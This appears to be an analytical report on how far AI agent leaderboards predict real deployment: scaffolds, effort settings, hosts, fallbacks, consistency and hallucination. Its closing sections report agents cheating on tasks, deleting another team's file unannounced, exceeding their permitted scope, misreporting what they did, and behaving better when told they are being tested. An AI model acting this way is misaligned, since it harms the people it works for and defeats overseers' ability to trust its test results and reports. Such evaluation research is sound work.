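Restriction of range also affects how to interpret a near-tie at the top of a leaderboard. If two agents score nearly the same on a benchmark, choosing the wrong one makes little difference on work like the benchmark's, but it could matter a lot on other work. In the example with r = 0.9, the shortlisted agents have 0.3 times the field's spread in leaderboard scores, but 0.51 times its spread in results on the buyer's task (the denominator of the fraction above). Some of that spread would be noise in the buyer's own measurements, and the rest would be real differences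 that the leaderboard doesn't show. Gemini 4 Argon's lead on the test closest to refunds may be one of them.

Narrow shortlists don't explain all of the disagreement. In the cybersecurity study, the same ten models had very similar patterns of scores on many other tasks, so the weak agreement within those two related pairs probably comes more from how the tasks were marked. Narrow shortlists also don't explain why people benefited so little from models that knew the right diagnosis.

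### A proposal to rank agents by predictive validity

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes that leaderboards should be judged by their predictive validity, and that agents should rise or fall according to how well their results carry over to new tasks. It sets out three tests, from mild to severe:

1. **New tasks of the same kind.** Split a benchmark at random, rank the agents on one part, and see whether the order holds on the other. Passing this test would show little, but failing it would be damning.
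2. **A different kind of task.** Rank the agents on all but one of a benchmark's subject areas, test them on the one left out, and repeat until each area has had its turn. For industrial agents, this might mean ranking them on chillers and testing them on hydraulic pumps.
3. **The same task in a different form.** Reword the requests, rename the equipment, shift the dates, or add irrelevant details, none of which should matter to an agent that understands the job.

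The paper describes another industrial benchmark, PHMForge, on which success fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests were worded as vaguely as a machine operator might word them. But the agents could still have ranked in the same order.

Each agent would then receive a combined score:

PV = α × average score − β × variation in its rank across the tests − γ × variation in its scores between tasks

The paper leaves the weights α, β and γ to be fitted later. Predictive validity is a correlation across a whole list of agents, so it can't be calculated for a single agent. The formula rewards consistency instead. Oddly, an agent that did unexpectedly well on a new kind of task would lose points for varying, just like one that did unexpectedly badly.

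To their credit, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues state in advance what results their position needs, and promise to publish it as refuted if a controlled experiment doesn't produce them:

- The ordinary ranking and the ranking on new tasks have a Spearman's rho below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests.
- Agents in the top three drop out of the top five in at least 10% of the splits.
- Agents with higher average scores also tend to vary more on new tasks, with a correlation above 0.2.
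- The top ten under the new score differs from the old top ten, with an overlap below 0.85 (the number of agents on both lists divided by the number on either).

Some of these conditions are too easy to meet. If the two top tens differ by a single agent, the overlap is 9/11, or 0.82, which already counts in favour of the proposal. If half of the variation in each set of scores is luck, the expected correlation is only 0.5 even when ability carries over perfectly to new tasks. A small benchmark could therefore meet the condition on rho just by being small. A fairer test would check whether the order changes more between different kinds of task than between two random sets of tasks of the same kind.

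The paper counts the competition's correlation of −0.13 as partial support for this first condition. The top of the interval, 0.45, is well below 0.85, so the result is some evidence against near-perfect agreement, but with 11 questions on each side, luck alone could keep the correlation low. The paper also cites the ImageNet replication as an example of ranks changing substantially after a modest change, but Recht and colleagues found that the ranks largely held.

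Nobody has yet run the full experiment. The paper acknowledges this and adds that its evidence comes from one field, industrial maintenance. All three tests are also run within a benchmark, so passing them would not show that an agent reduces false alarms or that machine operators overrule it less often.

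## Is the agent that is deployed the one that was ranked?

The deployed agent often differs from the one that was ranked. A leaderboard entry is a model at one reasoning setting, in one scaffold, on particular machines, on the day of the test. The buyer's agent can differ in each of these respects, sometimes without the buyer knowing. Some of these differences hardly matter, but others change scores by more than the gaps between the leading entries.

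Leaderboard entries don't always correspond one-to-one with models. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 held the first two places on Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, at its two highest effort settings ("max" and "xhigh"). Third place went to "Claude Fable 5 (with fallback)", which is two models, because Anthropic's safeguards route some requests to an older one.

### Scaffolds

A scaffold can make the same job easier or harder for a model. One scaffold might give the shop's refund agent a single tool that finds an order and its payment together, while another might make it search three databases, with more chances for error. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the scaffold alone changes scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. In February 2026, only 2.4 points separated first place from fifth on that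 benchmark.

A buyer choosing a model needs to consider the scaffold only if it helps some models more than others, because only then can it change their order. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) estimates how much the effect of a scaffold differs between models, using 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks. It uses generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing that splits the variation in scores by cause, such as the model, the scaffold and the task.

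### How reliable a ranking is, and for whom

The method produces a reliability coefficient:

reliability = signal / (signal + noise)

Signal is the variance in what the ranking is supposed to measure, and noise is the variance from anything else that can change the order. A coefficient of 1 means the scores reflect only what the buyer wants to know, and 0 means they reflect none of it. The coefficient is also the square of the correlation between the observed scores and the true differences.

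What counts as noise depends on the buyer. Suppose a model works unusually well in one scaffold. That is signal to a company buying the two together, but noise to a company that will put the model in a scaffold of its own. For the second company, the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking is

reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + E/(t × s))

Here t is the number of tasks, and s is the number of scaffolds in which each model attempts them. M is the variance of lasting differences between models. MT measures how much the models' relative performance changes from task to task, and MS measures how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold. E is the remaining variation, including chance.

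Adding tasks shrinks MT/t and E/(t × s) but does not change MS/s. If M is 1 and MS is 0.5, a benchmark with one scaffold can never exceed 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67, however many tasks it has. A second scaffold raises the limit to 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and reaching 0.9 would take five scaffolds.

Suppose also that MT is 1 and E is 3.3. A test with 50 tasks and one scaffold then has a reliability of 0.63. Doubling the tasks to 100 raises it only to 0.65. Running the original 50 tasks in two scaffolds takes the same number of runs and raises it to 0.77.

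For complete agents, the differences between scaffolds (S) and the model-scaffold effects move into the signal:

reliability = (M + S + MS) / (M + S + MS + (MT + ST + E)/t)

ST measures how much the scaffolds' relative performance changes from task to task. If S is 0.5 and ST is 1, the same 50 tasks rank complete agents with a reliability of 0.95. A set of results can therefore rank agents very reliably but provide only mediocre evidence about the models inside them.

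Hardy and colleagues found this pattern in real data. These ranges come from the nine benchmarks that supplied nearly all of the runs:

| What the buyer wants to know | Lowest benchmark | Highest benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Which complete agent is better on similar tasks | 0.935 | 0.994 |
| Which model is better across scaffolds | 0.148 | 0.841 |
| Whether two scaffolds rank the models alike | 0.151 | 0.852 |

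The reliability of 0.148 comes from Online-Mind2Web, a web navigation test with 300 tasks. Even with unlimited tasks, it would rise only to 0.153. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, a reliability of 0.148 means the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models is actually better about 63% of the time. At a reliability of 0.841, this rises to about 87%.

The figures for single benchmarks are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and many models ran in just one of them. The 95% interval for agreement between scaffolds is 0.004 to 0.577 on Online-Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 on CORE-Bench Hard, the benchmark with the best agreement. These intervals don't overlap, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the scaffold changes the ranking of models much more on some benchmarks than on others.

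The high figures for complete agents are consistent with the uncertainty at the top of SWE-bench Verified because they describe the whole field rather than a shortlist of close competitors. They also apply only to rankings. Scores were substantially less reliable on every benchmark.

Scaffolds may affect which tasks an agent solves more than how many it solves. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that this effect varies more between scaffolds than between models. Two refund agents with the same overall score could therefore fail on different cases, one on orders paid with two cards and the other on late returns.

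### Which leaderboards suit which buyers

A leaderboard of complete agents is most useful to someone buying one of those agents. Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes one for programming, the Coding Agent Index. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, led with 80 points. Claude Fable 5 scored 77 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Grok 4.5 scored 76 in Grok Build. A company buying Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol can rely on this order fairly closely, but one that plans to put the model in its own software can't, because it doesn't know how much of the lead comes from Codex.

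Other leaderboards run every model in the same scaffold. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Briefcase, the office-work test in its index, uses the company's own scaffold, Stirrup. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually good enough for comparing models, and warns that adjusting the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the test. A standard scaffold is fairer to the models, but the limit on reliability still applies to anyone who will use a different one.

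Such a buyer gets more from a ranking that covers several agent benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. They also estimated each model's strength separately from the effects of scaffolds and benchmarks, and compared the resulting ranking with four outside benchmarks. Kendall's tau averaged 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a ranking by plain average score. Three of those comparisons cover only six or seven models, but the estimates did better on all four. Model rankings can evidently carry over to new conditions reasonably well if they first account for scaffolds.

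### Reasoning effort

A higher effort setting usually improves the result, but the buyer pays for the extra reasoning and waits for it. Developers' best-known scores generally come from the highest setting. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* shows how much one model varies on version 5 of the index:

| Effort | Index score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 57 | 19.2 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 9.4 |
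| High | 55 | 8.0 |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 |
| Low | 43 | 3.1 |

Astra's cost per task ranged from $1.42 at low effort to $6.24 at max effort, according to Artificial Analysis. Max effort scores two points higher than high effort but takes more than twice as long. At low effort, Astra scores below Gemini 4 Argon, which scores 50. Opus 5.5 at low effort similarly scores below Claude Haiku 5.5.

The last point of score can be expensive. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Claude Fable 5.1 on an earlier version of the index. The model scored 65 at xhigh effort for $2.72 per task and 66 at max effort for $3.76, so one more point raised the cost per task by 38%. From low to max effort, its score rose from 58 to 66, while the amount of text it produced grew elevenfold.

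No good public record shows which settings buyers use, but many probably keep the default. For Claude Opus 5 the default is "high", two steps below the maximum, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives the model's cost per AA-Briefcase task as $17.79 at max, $14.26 at xhigh and $10.41 at high. A buyer on the default setting therefore pays 41% less per task than the top-ranked entry costs.

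In this case the buyer loses little in rank. Opus 5's three highest settings took the first three places on AA-Briefcase, so the default still beat every other model. One setting lower, at medium effort, Opus 5 scored 1470, behind GPT-5.6 Sol at max, which scored 1505. The shop can avoid most of this problem by deciding how much it can spend per refund and how long a customer can wait, then comparing only entries within those limits. Refunds are much shorter than most index tasks, so the cost ratios between settings will be more useful than the dollar amounts.

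### Computing limits

An agent that writes and runs programs also needs memory and processing power, and a benchmark has to limit both. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings, ranging from the amounts the benchmark's designers recommend for each task to no limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without limits than with the recommended amounts.

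The extra resources first reduced technical faults, then let the agent use approaches that had been impossible before. Under the strictest limits, the system shut down an agent's workspace if it exceeded its memory limit even for a moment, and 5.8% of attempts failed because of such faults. At three times the recommended amounts, faults fell to 2.1%, but success hardly changed, because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, success rose by almost 4 percentage points while faults fell by only 1.6. The agent could now install large software packages, for example.

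Limits can favour one model over another because models approach the same task differently. On a task that involves fitting a statistical model, some begin by installing a full set of data-analysis packages and run out of memory under tight limits, while others write the mathematics from scratch and finish. But Anthropic ran its main experiment on a single model and rigorously replicated the result only on other models of its own. The effect had the same direction for all of them but varied in size, so limits could plausibly change the order of a ranking, though the experiments did not demonstrate this.

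The effect also depends on the task. On 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads under 3 points on agent benchmarks until the computing setups are known to match. Anthropic competes on these leaderboards, but its advice casts as much doubt on its own small leads as on anyone else's.

A refund agent mostly sends short requests to the shop's other systems, so it needs little memory. A limit on turns is more likely to affect it. AutomationBench-AA allows 50 turns per task. If the shop's scaffold stops the agent after 10 to save money, the agent could find the order and check the policy but run out of turns before paying the refund.

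### Hosting companies

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so many companies run the same one and sell access through an API, which lets software send requests to the model. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 15 hosts for one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Even the five fastest range from 0.9 to 4.9 minutes per task, and the five cheapest range in price from $0.07 to $0.17.

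Hosts can also change how well the model works. Some quantize it, storing its weights with less numerical precision to save money. Some cut off long answers, accept less text, or make mistakes when they translate the model's output into commands for tools. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the combined effect in August by running the official weights itself and comparing each host with this reference copy. On a test of tool use, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, against 37% for the reference. The GLM-5.2 hosts with the tightest limits on answer length scored at most half the reference result on a set of hard reasoning questions. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, matched the reference to within its margin of error.

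A host may not apply the reasoning effort the buyer chose. Epoch AI found that requests for gpt-oss sent to Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter lost their effort setting on the way, so all three levels performed the same. Artificial Analysis also found that some hosts produced far less reasoning than others at the same requested level.

Tool use is where an agent is most exposed. Moonshot AI sent about 4,000 requests to each host of its Kimi K2 models and checked whether the resulting tool calls had a valid format. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives these results for November 2025:

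| Host | Valid calls, Kimi K2 0905 | Valid calls, Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4% | 95.7% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

If a refund takes three tool calls and 72% of calls are valid, about 37% of refunds would finish without a malformed call, assuming the errors are independent. A good scaffold would catch many of the malformed calls and retry them. The table also shows that a host's record with one model poorly predicts its record with another, even one from the same family.

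Moonshot sells access to its own models, so it has a reason to make other hosts look bad. But it published half of its test cases and accepts some of the blame. Its own service silently renamed tool calls into the form the model expects, which other hosts had to learn to do. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many other complaints to wrong settings for how randomly the model picks its words. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the project behind vLLM, a popular program for running models, recommends versions of Kimi K2 with a corrected template for formatting conversations. These faults can all be fixed, so a host's bad result from a year ago may no longer hold.

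Changing hosts can also affect which model comes out ahead. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) tested two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, on 1,000 support tickets with two hosts. Without worked examples, Llama led 0.378 to 0.355 on the first host and trailed 0.319 to 0.369 on the second. With examples, Llama scored 0.255 on the first host and 0.409 on the second, largely because fewer of its answers had an unreadable format, while Qwen's score barely changed. The second host also documented a higher numerical precision, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the host from that of the precision. Both models are also old and weak, and Llama's lead on the first host is small enough to be luck.

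Hosts also differ in how they report errors and how often they respond slowly. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied hosted models in late 2025 and found that some hosts marked failed requests as successful and returned an empty answer. A refund agent's scaffold could treat that as a decision to do nothing. The share of slow responses ranged from under 0.3% at some hosts to nearly 5% at others, although the researchers don't disclose what they counted as slow. Several of them work for AI Ping, which routes requests between hosts and benefits if buyers believe that hosts differ.

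A dishonest host could also answer some requests with a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), which presents a method for detecting this, explains that no single response reveals the substitution and that honest hosts already run the same model in different ways. Such cheating is therefore hard to prove, but that doesn't mean it is common.

### Chat products

In some organisations, staff use a model through a chat product such as ChatGPT instead of an API. The product adds its own hidden instructions and other software. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to seven chat systems and to the closest matching models in their developers' APIs. All seven chat systems scored lower than the API models, by an average of 3.4 percentage points.

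The order of the models also changed, with an average Spearman's rho of 0.52 between the two rankings across nine benchmarks. Rho was 0.11 on MMLU, where scores ranged from about 92% to 96%, and 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where they ranged from about 12% to 63%. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by five points through the API but lost to it by less than a point in the chat product.

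The researchers could not confirm that the chat products and the API used exactly the same version of a model, so some of the gap may come from the model itself. Adding publicly circulated copies of the chat products' hidden instructions to the API requests left the average gap in accuracy almost unchanged. The cause matters less to a buyer than the gap itself, because staff who use the chat product are affected either way. The tests were mostly short questions with tools switched off, so the gap might be different for longer work.

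### Fallback models

When Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first in June, the ranked entry was Fable 5 at max effort with Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, as a fallback. If Anthropic's safeguards flag a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 can answer instead. This happened on roughly 8% of the index's tasks, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

A company that uses the API gets the older model's answer to a flagged request only if it has enabled the fallback. Otherwise, the request is refused. Some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others scored what a customer would receive, including refusals and the older model's answers.

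The choice could have decided which model ranked first. Fable 5 led the best model from any other developer by about 5 points. If Opus 4.8 earned 60% of the available credit on the flagged tasks, and all tasks counted equally, losing those answers would have lowered Fable 5's score by 4.8 points. The real figure may be quite different, since nobody has published Opus 4.8's results on those tasks. Ordinary refund requests seem unlikely to trigger safeguards against dangerous uses, so the shop would probably see far fewer fallbacks. A security company could see fallbacks on far more than 8% of its tasks, and would then be giving much of its work to a model it didn't choose.

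### Updates after the test

Even if the deployed agent exactly matches the ranked one on the day of purchase, it may not stay the same, because developers and hosts can change a service without changing its name. Li and colleagues compared hosts' performance in the first week after listing a model with their performance in the last week of the study. Several models had become faster, but the researchers did not measure whether the quality of the answers had changed.

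Changes after launch often help the buyer. Epoch AI found that hosts ran GLM-4.6, a new model, noticeably worse than Qwen3, an established one, and notes that hosts tend to fix the bugs responsible over time. Leaderboards test new models as early as they can, so an early score may understate the performance a buyer gets a few months later, although an update can also break cases that used to work.

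Leaderboard scores don't always reflect these changes. Artificial Analysis dates its results for hosts and repeats the tests periodically. But it freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating when the model enters the index, so 15% of its index score would stay the same even if the model later changed.

Requesting a dated version of a model gives a buyer some protection against the model being replaced. Among the names in Wang and colleagues' audit, "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05" includes a date and normally refers to one fixed version, while "gpt-5.3-chat-latest" lets OpenAI replace the model behind it. If the supplier agrees, a contract can also keep the dated version available. The supplier can still change the safeguards, computing limits or serving software around the model.

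## Does the highest-ranked agent fail least often and least badly?

The highest-ranked agent doesn't always fail least often and least badly. Across the whole field, agents with higher scores tend to break fewer rules and give steadier results, but near the top, a buyer can often find an agent that ranks slightly lower and fails more safely. In late November 2026, for example, the top model on the Intelligence Index cheated about five times as often in one set of tests as the second-ranked model.

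Even if the shop gets exactly the agent that a leaderboard tested, the manager still needs to know whether it treats identical refund requests alike, admits when it doesn't know the policy, stays within its limits, and resists customers who try to trick it into paying. An agent can be good at one of these and poor at another.

### Consistency

Most leaderboards report an average, which doesn't show which cases an agent gets wrong. Suppose two refund agents both succeed on 80% of attempts. Agent A has an 80% chance of success on every case. Agent B always succeeds on 80% of the cases and always fails on the other 20%.

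The measure that separates them is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If p is the agent's success rate on one task,

pass^k = average of p^k over all tasks

With k = 1, this is the ordinary average, and both agents score 0.80. With k = 8, agent A scores 0.8^8, or about 0.17, while agent B still scores 0.80. Any other agent with an 80% average falls between them. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and agent A scores almost 100% on it at k = 8.

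If each customer makes one request, both agents get a fifth of refunds wrong, but agent B has the advantage of always failing on the same requests. If those all turn out to involve orders paid with two cards, the shop can send such orders to a clerk and trust the agent with the rest. Agent A can fail on any request, so two customers with the same complaint may get different answers. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that such inconsistency could damage a company's reputation and expose it to legal claims.

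Agent A is better if the shop can spot a failure before any money moves. A second attempt then raises A's success rate from 80% to 96%, whereas B would fail again.

A buyer can't tell A from B on most leaderboards. Artificial Analysis generally scores agents by their average success on single attempts, even when it repeats a test. It runs each AutomationBench-AA workflow only once, so the results don't show whether an agent would succeed again. It uses pass^5 for a data-analysis test, AA-AnalystAgent, but that test doesn't count towards the Intelligence Index.

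### Whether reliability rises with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, where they kept only 26 of the 50 cases because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

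Their twelve measures fall into four groups:

- **Consistency.** They ran each task five times and compared the outcomes, the actions the agent took, the order of those actions, and the cost.
- **Robustness.** They reworded each request in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and field names.
- **Predictability.** They asked the agent how confident it was after each task. Three measures compare its confidence with its results.
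- **Safety.** An AI judge checked whether the agent broke any rules, and how much harm each violation could do.

The outcome consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of attempts on which the agent succeeds. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A would score 0.36 and agent B 1.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

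Whether the reliability gains are small depends partly on the scale. In the tracker's table, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The best agent's distance from a perfect score is 58% smaller than the worst agent's for reliability and 76% smaller for accuracy, so reliability does lag, but by less than the raw ranges suggest.

The agents rank in a similar order on accuracy and overall reliability. The rank correlation is 0.88, which is strong evidence for using ranks to weed out bad agents. Ranks are less helpful for choosing among good ones. The most accurate agent was third on reliability, and the most reliable agent was fourth on accuracy, with 74.6%. Among the six most accurate agents, the correlation is only 0.43, although their reliability scores are all within 0.03 of one another.

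The overall score hides large differences between the individual measures. These correlations come from the same table:

| Measure | A high score means that | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Tasks given 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time | 0.85 |
| Compliance | The agent rarely breaks a rule | 0.84 |
| Outcome consistency | Repeated runs succeed or fail alike | 0.57 |
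| Discrimination | The agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails | 0.42 |
| Harm severity | Violations are mild when they occur | 0.39 |
| Prompt robustness | Rewording a request doesn't lower accuracy | 0.15 |

With only 15 agents, a correlation below about 0.5 is not clearly different from zero. So there is good evidence that more accurate agents break fewer rules, but little evidence that they handle rewording better. Compliance and accuracy overlap somewhat by design, because one of the rules on τ-bench is to charge or refund the correct amount. An agent that gets the amount wrong usually fails the task as well as breaking the rule. Wrong amounts were the most common violation for every model, which is a problem for a shop that wants to automate refunds.

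The most accurate agent also broke the fewest rules, in about 1% of tasks, and its violations were the mildest. The next two agents were within one percentage point of it on accuracy but broke rules in about 3% and 6% of tasks, so a buyer who chose the top agent for its accuracy would have been lucky. These rates are rough because they are based on few violations and an AI judge's assessments. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. As a result, the agent with the 6% rate ranks second on that score.

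The same top agent tied for last on discrimination. It scored 0.54, and an agent that assigned confidence at random would score 0.5. The shop could not use this agent's stated confidence to decide which refunds a clerk should check.

Consistency is not always good either. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, scored 0.80 on outcome consistency, ahead of ten others, because it kept failing the same tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs vary more.

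The study has other limits. Each benchmark used a single scaffold, and Hardy and colleagues point out that an agent can get consistent results in one scaffold but rank differently in another. The researchers also turned off the randomness in how models pick words wherever they could, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in use. The tested models are all older than November's leaders.

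The researchers also corrected an earlier version of their consistency formula, which scored a task zero unless all five outcomes were identical. They found that some agents could access GAIA's answers, for instance by visiting websites that host copies of the benchmark, and they blocked the routes they found.

### Admitting ignorance

An agent that doesn't know the refund policy should say so. Most benchmarks give no credit for this, but AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge in the Intelligence Index, does. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports each model's accuracy, net score and hallucination rate.

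net score = % right − % wrong

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

The second formula gives the hallucination rate, which is how often a model makes something up when it should have declined. In the latest results, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference between the two means it answers about 12% of the questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

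Which of the two is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a cautious model gets 60% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 4% on the rest, so it gets 1.6% of all questions wrong. If a right answer is worth 1, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer −w, Fable scores 79 − 12w per hundred questions and the cautious model scores 60 − 1.6w. Fable is ahead until w reaches about 1.8. For a quiz, w might be 1 or less. For a refund agent that quotes a policy to an angry customer, a wrong answer could easily do many times more harm than a right answer does good.

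A low hallucination rate alone is a poor reason to choose a model. LFM3-1.7B ranks third, with 8%, but it is a very small model that presumably can answer few of the questions correctly and mostly declines.

The hallucination rate makes up 5% of the index, so a model with a rate of 57%, roughly Fable's, would score only 2.7 points lower than an otherwise equal model with a rate of 4%. Better coding could more than make up for that.

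Different models have led on accuracy and on hallucination rate since the benchmark launched. At launch in November 2025, Grok 4 was the most accurate model, while Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In a 2026 update, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first on accuracy, at 57%, but third on net score, at 20, so it answered about 37% of the questions incorrectly. A version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate in that update.

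Still, the overall trend is encouraging for people who choose by rank. A model that can answer more questions correctly has fewer chances to make things up. Fable 5.2 is wrong on about 12% of the questions, a third of GPT-5.5's share, even though the current version of the benchmark has dropped some of the easiest questions.

A newer ranking treats confidence as part of the score. Artificial Analysis' *Decision Index v2.1* covers models that choose from a fixed set of options, such as "refund", "refuse" or "ask a person", and give a probability for each. Most of its components score an answer as

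50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

where p is the probability the model gave its chosen option, and c is 1 if that option was right and 0 if it was wrong. A model that is 90% sure scores 99.5 if it is right and 9.5 if it is wrong. At 50% it scores 87.5 or 37.5, so a model that may well be wrong does better if it admits its doubt. Another 15% of the index depends on whether a decision stays the same when someone rewords the question or moves the options around. This is close to what the shop needs for sorting refund requests, though it doesn't test whether an agent can then carry out the refund.

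### Obedience to limits

An agent can also reach its goal in a way its owner would not have allowed. AutomationBench-AA penalises broken guardrails, but it makes up only 5% of the Intelligence Index, so an agent that broke them in an extra 10% of workflows would lose at most half a point.

Some tests measure failures directly. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary.

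In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several programming teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without telling anyone. A refund agent told to clear a backlog could similarly close disputed cases without paying them.

These are some of the results for 20 models:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Place on the Intelligence Index |
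|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 2nd in November |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 1st in November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 1st in late October |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 3rd in November |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 1st in August |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Not in the top three |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Not in the top three |

November's top three all cheated far less than the two worst models, so a buyer who picked any of them would have avoided the most serious problem. But ranking first did not mean cheating least. Astra cheated less than Fable 5.2, and August's leader cheated more than three times as often as its successor, Opus 5.5.

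The smaller differences are uncertain. Faisal reports a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, which has the same score as Fable 5.2. The lower end is close to Astra's result, so the evidence that Astra cheats less than the Claude models is only suggestive. The difference between 4% and 51% is too large for any plausible error to explain.

The developer seems to matter at least as much as general capability. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google's Gemini 4 models had cheating rates from 8.0% to 19.5%, though some of them rank very high on the index.

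*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines how models behaved in cybersecurity tests with rules about what a model may do to find a hidden code. Every model broke the rules some of the time, and AISI found no clear trend with capability. It attributes much of the difference between models to how their developers trained them.

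Newer models are not always more obedient than older ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first place on the Intelligence Index in September, exceeded its permitted scope more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI simulated the actions and turned off the safeguards that would normally block them, so the finding shows what the model attempts rather than what a customer would see.

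All of these rates depend on the tests as well as the models. Gray Swan's average gives every scenario the same weight, so an agent that games a scoring rule can look as bad as one that deletes a colleague's file, though the shop would care much more about the deleted file. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although Faisal reports that it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

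### How hard it is to catch an agent cheating

Counts of cheating can be too low, because both people and AI judges miss cases when they review runs. AISI used an AI monitor to read the transcripts and describes its counts as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its transcript tool found, but also warns that the tool may have missed some.

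Asking the agent doesn't solve the problem, because models in AISI's tests did not reliably report what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known shortcuts in terminal tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one, without the need for a judge. The software would miss any other shortcut that an agent found.

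### When a model recognises a test

A clean test record is less reassuring if the model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on this. The researcher took a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut and added one line to the instructions, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, took it in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it.

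This is troubling, but it doesn't show that Fable 5.2 spots tests on its own. If it had already recognised this one, the extra line should have made little difference. The model may also have taken the line as a hint that the shortcut was forbidden. The experiment used one deliberately obvious task, and peralice, who did the work in a couple of days, calls the results very tentative.

Fable 5.2 also did very well on a larger set of tasks that peralice's group is developing, cheating in about 10% of runs overall and in almost none on most of the tasks. Opus 5.5, the next best model, cheated in about 30%. Gray Swan scored both models at 4.1%, so a buyer who consulted only one of these tests could see either a large difference between the models or none.

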